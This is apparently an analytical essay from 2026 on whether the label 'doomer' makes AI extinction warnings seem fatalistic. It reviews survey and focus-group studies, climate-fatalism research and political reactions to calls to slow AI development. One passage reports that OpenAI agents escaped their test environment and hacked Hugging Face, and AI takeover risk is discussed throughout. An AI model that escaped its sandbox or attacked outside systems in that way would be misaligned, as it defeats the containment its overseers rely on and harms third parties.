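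### Disbelief or despair?

Messages about existential risk do badly against messages about other AI concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest overall, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth.

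This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them works. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 made people more likely to sign a petition or less likely. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

The ranking also doesn't show why extinction came last. Participants may have found the message far-fetched or hopeless, or cared more about a message on children. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They think a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may set off psychological defences that lead people to dismiss it. That would be disbelief rather than fatalism, since people who dismiss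 a warning have not concluded that they are doomed. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy, acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They add that safety advocates may misjudge how the public will respond because frightening warnings moved many advocates to act.

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 also point towards disbelief. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to scripts about AI. The first-round script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Yet whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems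 and a "kill switch".

For the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no scores or number of participants. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the account of the hack may not explain the whole effect.

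Some participants doubted that regulation would work. Liberals worried that companies would break the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that nothing would hold China back if the United States restrained itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. They had little faith in one policy but some in another, so a single question about efficacy can't identify a fatalist.

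*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) also reports experiments in which reading about a concrete harm, the deceptive use of AI in elections, made people more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Even in one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a stop.

Making a danger concrete may alarm people more than saying it is near. In March 2024 Anil Menon and a colleague told some Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, told others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who heard that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who heard that it was distant. Safety advocates who stress that time is short may therefore cause less alarm than they hope, though people could react differently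 to a deadline for preventing extinction than to one for losing a job.

All these researchers collected their data before September 2026, when warnings of extinction reached a much wider public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that month that people outside AI companies increasingly heard these warnings as a safety alarm. It compared them to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. If that is right, disbelief may now be less common than in these experiments, and despair might be more common.

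### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Critics such as Emily Bender think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

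They then compared the people who had read about existential risks with the control group:

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
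| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The significance judgements account for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. If extinction warnings distracted people, the last three rows should show consistent falls. Only one figure is negative, and the effect did not reappear in the third experiment. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

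This is good evidence against distraction, at least after a brief exposure to headlines, but we can learn very little about fatalism from it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, measured support for AI policies. The main text of the article doesn't report those answers, which would help to show whether the warnings discouraged action. The data are public, so other researchers could analyze them.

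### Climate fatalism

In climate research, where "doomer" often does mean a fatalist, studies have measured fatalism separately from fear. Researchers who analysed two international surveys, covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, defined "climate fatalism" as the belief that climate change is unstoppable. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to change their behaviour and more willing to pay to address it, while those who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to do either. Fatalism also affected the link between seeing a danger and acting on it, presumably by weakening it.

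So pessimism about the danger and fatalism about the response were associated with opposite behaviour. A campaigner who treated everyone frightened by climate change as a fatalist would dismiss the people most willing to help.

The surveys don't prove that fatalism causes inaction. Someone who doesn't want to give up flying or pay more for petrol might decide that climate change is unstoppable because that gives them an excuse. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly telling some people that a problem is solvable and others that it isn't, though convincing people that a problem is unsolvable would be ethically questionable.

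People can also use fatalism as an argument against policies they dislike. *Discourses of climate delay* (2020) sorts arguments for delaying climate action into 12 types, which it keeps separate from denial of climate change and from personal attacks. William Lamb, its lead author, explains in a guest post that these fall into four groups (Lamb (2020), in *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action*):

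- Some redirect responsibility, for example by saying that other countries should act first.
- Some promote solutions that won't change much, such as relying on future electric planes instead of flying less.
- Some emphasise the downsides of climate policy, such as lost jobs.
- Some surrender, on the grounds that society can't change or that it is already too late.

Only the surrender argument is fatalistic. People who make the other arguments appear to accept that cutting emissions is possible but object to how it is done, who should do it or its downsides. Lamb worries that the surrender argument creates fear and resignation, and leads people to overlook measures that have already worked in many countries, such as phasing out coal.

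The typology describes the arguments people make but doesn't measure their effects. Lamb acknowledges that each argument contains some truth and that it is often unclear whether a person repeating one wants delay. Critics say the typology pays too little attention to who is speaking and in what setting. This matters for surrender arguments, because an oil executive and an exhausted campaigner could say "it's too late" for very different reasons.

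Workshops in Britain in 2020 and 2021 give some idea of how these arguments affect people. *Discourses of climate inaction undermine public support* reports that participants strongly supported many low-carbon ways of living in principle, but that four common narratives, including the claim that change is impossible, limited their belief in a fair low-carbon future. A poll that measured only support for that future would not have shown their doubt that anyone could bring it about.

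Advocates can delay action too. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, gives the example of campaigners who insist on transformational change and reject smaller steps. An AI campaigner who called anything short of a worldwide ban worthless would make a similar mistake if licensing or chip controls could reduce the risk.

### What carries over to AI

The distinction between how dangerous a problem is and whether it can be stopped carries over easily from climate change to AI, as does the method of asking people about each. Climate researchers conclude from this distinction that the problem should be presented as difficult but solvable. That advice also fits Johanna's result that people who were more confident in regulation also tended to support it. But fatalism may not have the same effect in both debates, for several reasons.

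Individuals can do more about their own emissions than about superintelligence. A climate fatalist can stop recycling or refuse to pay a green tax, and surveys can detect this. Most people can do little to reduce the risk from AI except vote, sign petitions or write to politicians.

Climate damage also varies in severity, so someone who thinks it is too late to keep warming below 1.5°C can still try to keep it below 2°C. Extinction has no milder version, so "it's too late" might discourage people more in the AI debate. Climate campaigners can also point to policies that have worked, while AI campaigners mostly have to argue by analogy with other technologies, which may make it harder to convince people that action can work.

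Politicians may also express a different form of surrender about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, describes industry witnesses who often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal told people who wanted a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", even though he thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away. His view resembles the climate argument that society can't change. He was fatalistic about AI's arrival even though he was trying to regulate the technology.

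The hearings can't show that the industry's claims persuaded him, since he may have reached the same view by counting votes. An experiment could test the effect of such claims by giving people the same warning about AI and telling only half of them that its development is inevitable. If that half supported a pause less but rated the danger the same, talk of inevitability would have reduced the support, and the people responsible would include many who think AI will turn out well.

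AI researchers could also copy the way climate researchers measure behaviour. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested interventions against each other in 63 countries. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, which appears to draw on the same experiment, describes 51,224 participants in 60 countries who each received one of 11 interventions or read a literary passage as a control. Participants rated their beliefs and their support for nine policies, and could then volunteer for a tedious number-checking task linked to tree planting, which took more effort than stating support for a policy.

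One of the study's four statements about belief was that action is "necessary to avoid a global catastrophe". Someone could agree with this and still think it was too late to act, so an AI version of the study should include a question about whether action would be enough.

### How to test the word "doomer"

None of these experiments varied the label given to the person issuing the warning, but their results suggest that a label could matter. In the first Engagious focus groups, the same executives convinced liberals but not conservatives, and Johanna found that an article's credibility influenced how people responded to it. If "doomer" makes a speaker less credible, it could weaken their warning. But this is a guess, and the insult could also have no effect or win the speaker some sympathy.

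A cheap experiment could test the effect of the "doomer" label. Participants read a short warning from a fictional computer scientist, Anna Reed, that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. The introduction calls her "a computer scientist" for half of them and "a computer scientist and AI doomer" for the other half. Half of each group also reads a sentence in which Reed says that an international ban would prevent the catastrophe. The experimenter assigns the four versions at random.

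Participants then answer questions about Reed's beliefs before giving their own:

1. How likely does Reed think a catastrophe is if governments do nothing?
2. How likely does she think it is if they agree to a ban?
3. Does she think anything could prevent it?

A reader who gives the same high number twice and answers "no" to the third question has taken her for a fatalist. Suppose the share of readers who do so looks like this (the figures are invented):

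| | No label | "Doomer" |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 20% | 35% |
| Warning and ban | 5% | 8% |

With these figures, the label adds 15 percentage points to the misreading when Reed doesn't mention a remedy, and only 3 when she does. Leaving out the remedy adds 15 points even without the label. Opponents who use the word and advocates who forget to say what would help would then be about equally to blame, and one sentence from the advocate would prevent most of the confusion. If the label instead added 15 points whether or not she mentioned a remedy, clearer language from advocates would not remove its effect.

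A study would need about 280 people in each of four groups, or 1,120 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two label effects at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a difference half that size would take roughly four times as many people.

The experimenter should ask participants separately how credible they find Reed, how dangerous they think AI is and whether they would support a ban. The label might make people think she exaggerates, even if they still understand that she wants to prevent the catastrophe. It would then harm her cause without causing anyone to mistake pessimism for fatalism. Another group could read that Reed is an "AI safety advocate", to check whether any label has the same effect.

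Some participants won't know the word "doomer". The experimenter could ask everyone at the end what they think it means and compare people who answer "someone who expects disaster" with people who answer "someone who has given up". Asking at the beginning would give away the purpose of the study. Recording participants' politics would also help, as would varying whether an opponent, a journalist or Reed herself uses the word.

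Another version could test whether warning readers about the label prevents the misunderstanding or only teaches them the insult. Lamb mentions emerging research which suggests that people can resist misleading arguments if they learn about them in advance. In this version, Reed could say, "People call me a doomer, but I think we can stop this", much as the second Engagious script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction.

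## What the label does to the debate

People who object to the word "doomer" say it damages the AI debate in several ways, but most of their evidence is personal impressions. When the head of Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down in September 2026, the officials who opposed him mostly didn't use the word, though headline writers and commentators did.

### Beliefs and identities

The forum writer Ruby's main objection to the word is that it turns a belief into an identity. People who think, on the evidence they have seen, that AI will probably go badly can change their minds next week, but once they are "doomers", doing so means leaving a group. Such groups already exist, because people tend to believe what those around them believe. In Ruby's view, naming them makes it easier to argue about which tribe is better instead of arguing about AI. Ruby accepts "rationalist" as a label because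 it describes a lasting group that people choose to join. An estimate of AI risk should change with the evidence, and the name "doomer" mostly comes from other people.

The argument is plausible, but Ruby gives no example of anyone clinging to an opinion because of the label. One commenter on the forum instead blames social media, where people post to their own followers, and predicts that dropping one word would make a negligible difference.

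Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some observers who used to doubt warnings of an AI takeover have partly changed their minds. It also describes a November report by the research group METR on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, from which Anthropic had redacted the most important data. A sceptic complained that too much was missing, and Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who fears very rapid progress, agreed that the debate needs far better evidence.

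Some arguments do turn personal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) jokes that he challenged Pinker to a debate only because California law forbids duels, and he calls Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable. But he is objecting to alleged insults and bad faith, so the quarrel could have become just as bitter without the word "doomer".

### Keeping quiet

People who fear being called doomers may hide how worried they are. The nearest thing to first-hand evidence comes from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear to him in private. He doesn't blame the label, and an executive might worry about looking foolish, or about investors and lawyers, even if the label didn't exist.

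In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest that technical researchers may have written so little about extinction partly because the press relied on science fiction, which they call "a deterrent for some academics". They give no data for this, and they also offer other explanations, such as computer scientists' lack of practice in writing about the harm their work might do.

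The label doesn't silence everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has kept informing the public about AI's risks even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports a later count of roughly 1,400. But these counts leave out anyone who kept quiet.

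An anonymous survey could find AI researchers who keep their concerns private. It would ask how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they would give a journalist the same figure, and what would stop them. The answers to choose from would include ridicule, uncertainty, an employer's rules and money. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so some of his colleagues have a strong financial reason to say nothing. No published survey appears to have asked these questions.

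### Does the word make AI a party issue?

Some of Trump's allies use the "doomer" label to link concern about AI risk to Democrats. David Sacks, who attacked a "doomer cult" in 2025, has also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, according to the Axios report *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). The Dossier makes the same link by pointing out that Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to Kamala Harris, funds work on AI risk.

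Politicians didn't divide so neatly, however. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), a conservative column, says that calling the warnings a hoax is unhelpful and that people should accept a slowdown where prudence requires one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI companies most feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the midterm elections.

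The left was divided too. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* criticises progressives for "doomer dismissal", their habit of treating warnings like Coxon's as marketing for the companies. It says nobody could explain how an employee who denounced Anthropic as he left was advertising the company.

The word "doomer" may harden attitudes among people who already follow Sacks, but it hasn't produced a clean split between the parties. To show that it polarises voters, a researcher would need to find that the gap between Republicans and Democrats widens more among people who hear the word often than among similar people who don't.

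### 10%, 25% and 95%

The label hides differences between estimates. In September 2025, Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported that Dario Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger's estimate is above 10% within a decade, and Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a reporter an estimate of 99.5%. The Dossier has used "doomers" both for supporters of a permanent ban, such as Yudkowsky's organisation, and for people who back Amodei's much milder plan.

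Treating everyone labeled a "doomer" alike can lead to mistakes about policy. Suppose Amodei thinks a two-year slowdown would cut the risk from 25% to 15%, while someone else thinks it would cut the risk from 95% to 92%. Amodei then has more reason to support the slowdown, because he expects it to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points and the other person expects only 3. The more worried person might reject it as a distraction from a ban.

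Dropping the word wouldn't remove every ambiguity. Axios had asked Amodei for the probability that AI destroys humanity, but "really, really badly" could include outcomes that people survive. (He also said he hated the term "p(doom)".)

### If not "doomer", then what?

Replies to Ruby's essay include some good arguments for keeping the word "doomer". One participant uses it for people who share a cluster of beliefs that he associates with the forum and MIRI. "AI pessimist", one of Ruby's suggested replacements, covers only one of those beliefs. Another participant points out that "AI pessimist" would also describe Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who are scathing about talk of extinction. A third says that staff at some AI safety organisations in Berkeley commonly use "doomer", often without meaning it as an insult.

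One critic says that anyone who wants to abolish the "doomer" label has to offer another name. The movement used to call itself the AI safety community, until Yudkowsky campaigned to replace that with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which few people adopted. The critic says the movement spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, and people have to call it something. He would rather be rude than inaccurate, but he promises to switch as soon as the movement agrees on a name.

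He is right that a political movement needs a name, but one name doesn't have to cover everybody. The movement could take its name from the programme he mentions, since "supporters of a pause" and "supporters of a treaty" describe what people want. When the subject is risk, a speaker can give people's estimates of it. Ruby recommends phrases like "people who assign 80+% to Doom". These are probably too long for headlines, but Ruby considers the length an advantage because it makes discussing people more trouble than discussing arguments.

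More precise terms would help people who misunderstand one another, but they wouldn't stop anyone who wants to make an argument look silly. For example, the Daily Wire attacked the September warnings as "hysteria", which is no kinder than "doomerism".

Safety advocates have their own insult, "AI risk denier". In the discussion of Ruby's essay, one participant imagined opponents answering, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers", and another asked whether anyone had done that. The Nation has now put the phrase in a headline. The label has the same fault as "doomer", because it lumps together people who think extinction is very unlikely and people who refuse to look at the evidence.

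### Coxon's warning and Amodei's proposal

The most serious complaint against the label is that it leads people to answer a policy proposal as if it were a prophecy. Readers can check this against what each person said during the events of September 2026.

On 8 September Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* carefully summarizes his argument. He called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. He said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

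His post passed 150 million views but contained little that a government could act on. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he named no project to shut down and no law to pass. But she also quotes him asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. In that appeal, he rejects the idea that AI development is inevitable.

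Coxon was more specific in interviews. He told Fox News that countries had no choice but to cooperate. The Daily Wire thought him hysterical but still concluded that he wanted governments to slow AI down and regulate it at home and internationally. A reporter on the public television station TPT also said that he was putting the onus on government. So whether he sounded like a prophet or a campaigner depended partly on which of his statements people had seen.

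Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and was plainly a proposal. He wanted companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could catch up, and he set out three steps:

- Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees. Anthropic would do this whatever the others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
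- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says, without asking for a halt, that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers spent it on alignment.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Dario Amodei wanted the capabilities themselves to improve more slowly, so Musk agreed with him less than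 his first statement suggests.

### Who answered the proposal?

An opponent can answer a call to slow down by arguing that the danger is negligible, that slowing down wouldn't reduce it, or that a slowdown would sacrifice too much. Saying that doom isn't inevitable doesn't answer the call, because the people making it already assume that.

| Speaker | Quoted words | "Doomer" in the quoted remarks? | What the reply addresses |
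|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, before Amodei's essay | "It's going to be fine" | No | The prediction |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | "doom loop" | No | Mostly the prediction |
| Sacks, 13 September | "go ahead" | No | The proposal, in part |
| Mike Johnson, House speaker | "we will lose the race to China" | No | A moratorium and hasty legislation |
| JD Vance, vice president | "Trojan horse" | No | The companies' motives for wanting regulation |
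| Trump, 14 September | "SICK conspiracy" | No | The proposal and its supporters' motives |
| Trump, 21 September | "Hoax" | No | The prediction and the proposal |
| The Dossier | "U.N. for AI" | Yes, about a dozen times | The proposal |

Trump came closest to treating the warnings as prophecy. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) quotes him as saying that there will always be "something to stop them", perhaps "a little gear". In a post reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he likened people who warn about AI to people who had said global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. But in the same post he refused to "stifle Growth", which is an argument about the harm of slowing down, and he conceded that AI might need restraining when he said that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to".

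Sacks answered the proposal most directly. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling Altman and Amodei that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and that they should stop pretending they needed permission. This is a fair challenge to a company that could slow down by itself, but it doesn't address the rest of the plan. Amodei had said some agreements between companies would need government support, and Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination.

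Johnson responded to Amodei by telling CNN that there shouldn't be a moratorium, because China would overtake the United States. Amodei hadn't proposed a moratorium, and he wanted restrictions on advanced chips so that a slowdown wouldn't help China. Johnson's objection fits Sanders's plan for a pause much better.

Michael dismissed the fears as a "doom loop", then said that the market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harm. He therefore agreed with the people whose fears he dismissed that action would help, although he had more confidence in the market than they did. PJ Media reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told Trump that "those predictions" were inconsistent with America winning the AI race. Even if Huang was right, the predictions could still be correct.

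The Dossier article uses the word "doomer" alongside a description of Amodei's proposal, which includes third-party monitors, government intervention and a deal with China. It objects that compliance costs would drive out small competitors, which is a serious criticism of the policy. It also calls the plan "unilateral disarmament", but this is not a serious criticism because Amodei's third step depends on other countries agreeing.

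### Where the headlines got the word

In the remarks quoted by WYSO, Raw Story and Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump blames "negative forces", a hoax and a conspiracy, but never uses the word "doomer". Axios ran Basu's report under a headline about "Trump's war on AI doomers", and Basu uses the phrase "AI doomerism" twice. PJ Media also put the word in its headline and repeats Basu's sentence about Trump's "campaign against AI doomerism". A reader of either Axios or PJ Media could easily think Trump had chosen the term.

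The Dossier similarly adds the label when describing other people's remarks. Vance asked why companies were begging for regulation, and the article describes him as finding holes in "the doomer play". It also reports that Huang dismissed the "doomer campaign" as "made up", although only "made up" is his wording.

Other outlets used the label to sort people or to attract readers. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) is presented as a guide to who is who. Lichtenberg's headline is about why "this AI doomer moment" spread so widely, but the word "doomer" doesn't appear in the article. An unnamed Trump official may have said "OK, 'doomer'", according to the headline of Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity?*, which credits CNN. But the text below the headline gets the joke wrong and describes the official as having become a doomer, so it is a poor source for what anyone said.

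These headlines can mislead readers about who was arguing with whom. Trump's targets included Democrats, opponents of data centres and the heads of companies that build AI, and these groups didn't share one view about extinction.

### Did the summer's incidents change anything?

Forlini thinks the Hugging Face hack in July gave the public a concrete example of AI going wrong, but there is little sign that it changed what "doomer" means.

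The word was already becoming somewhat less of an insult before July. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* used it to mean something like "taking the danger seriously", applying it to officials who were reconsidering their scorn for AI safety after the release of a new model. Tom's Guide's *I had ChatGPT explain the 7 main arguments AI doomers make*, from November, also uses it as an established name, and says that the incidents lend some credence to the doomers' belief that an AI could cause disaster by pursuing a harmless command too literally. ChatGPT replied to that argument that giving an AI a rigid goal and too much authority is "a deployment choice", and not unavoidable. Many people with high risk estimates would agree, which is why they want rules about deployment.

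Suspicion of the people giving warnings also remained strong. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying claims that AI safety was a paid influence campaign, much the same accusation Marc Andreessen had made in 2023. Johnston admits that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

By November, several people who warned about AI were saying explicitly that the outcome wasn't fixed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". He also urged the industry to question whether superintelligence was inevitable, Common Dreams reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says he has always believed that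 people can change the risk by their actions.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticised that essay on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that careless developers can make the danger much worse, but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution are enough to make it acceptably small. He calls even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry "woefully inadequate". An opponent could call both men doomers, but both think that action matters, and they disagree about how much humanity needs.

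### Would they have disagreed anyway?

The policy argument would probably have gone much the same way if nobody had known the word "doomer". Trump repeatedly gave growth and China as his reasons. When asked about extinction, he said he wasn't concerned about it but worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI" (Mason, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly explains that an administration that treats technological leadership as a matter of national security can call any slowdown dangerous. Vance had suggested as early as February 2025 that AI companies might want regulation to crush future competitors, which is very close to his "Trojan horse" argument.

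China's response also suggests that opposition to a slowdown does not depend on the "doomer" label. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Trump had said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Each side thought a slowdown would benefit the other.

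Officials who heard the same insults also disagreed with one another. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried, while most of the administration was accelerationist. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) also describes a split over whether to rein in AI. According to Platformer and the Los Angeles Times, a model with extraordinary hacking abilities made some officials more cautious in the spring.

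Circumstances also explain the public's reaction more easily than vocabulary does. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint and whose post drew 6.1 million views. Between the two posts, most Americans turned against data centres. By September 2026, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly wasn't a good thing. Lichtenberg also suggests that a post can spread because people see others spreading it, whether or not it is true. The label existed throughout this period and didn't prevent one such warning from reaching a larger audience than any before it.

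The word may still have influenced people, but these events can't show whether it did, because nobody observed the same dispute without it. The case shows only that officials can dismiss a warning as a prophecy without saying "doomer", and that a writer can use the word a dozen times and still discuss the proposal.

Researchers could easily study the label's effect using news agency articles, because many outlets print the same Associated Press or Bloomberg article under their own headlines. They could collect articles about AI warnings that ran both with and without "doomer" in the headline, and check whether readers' comments discuss the proposed policy or only the end of the world. Outlets with hostile readers may prefer hostile headlines, so the researchers would also need to compare each outlet's comments with those under its other articles about AI.
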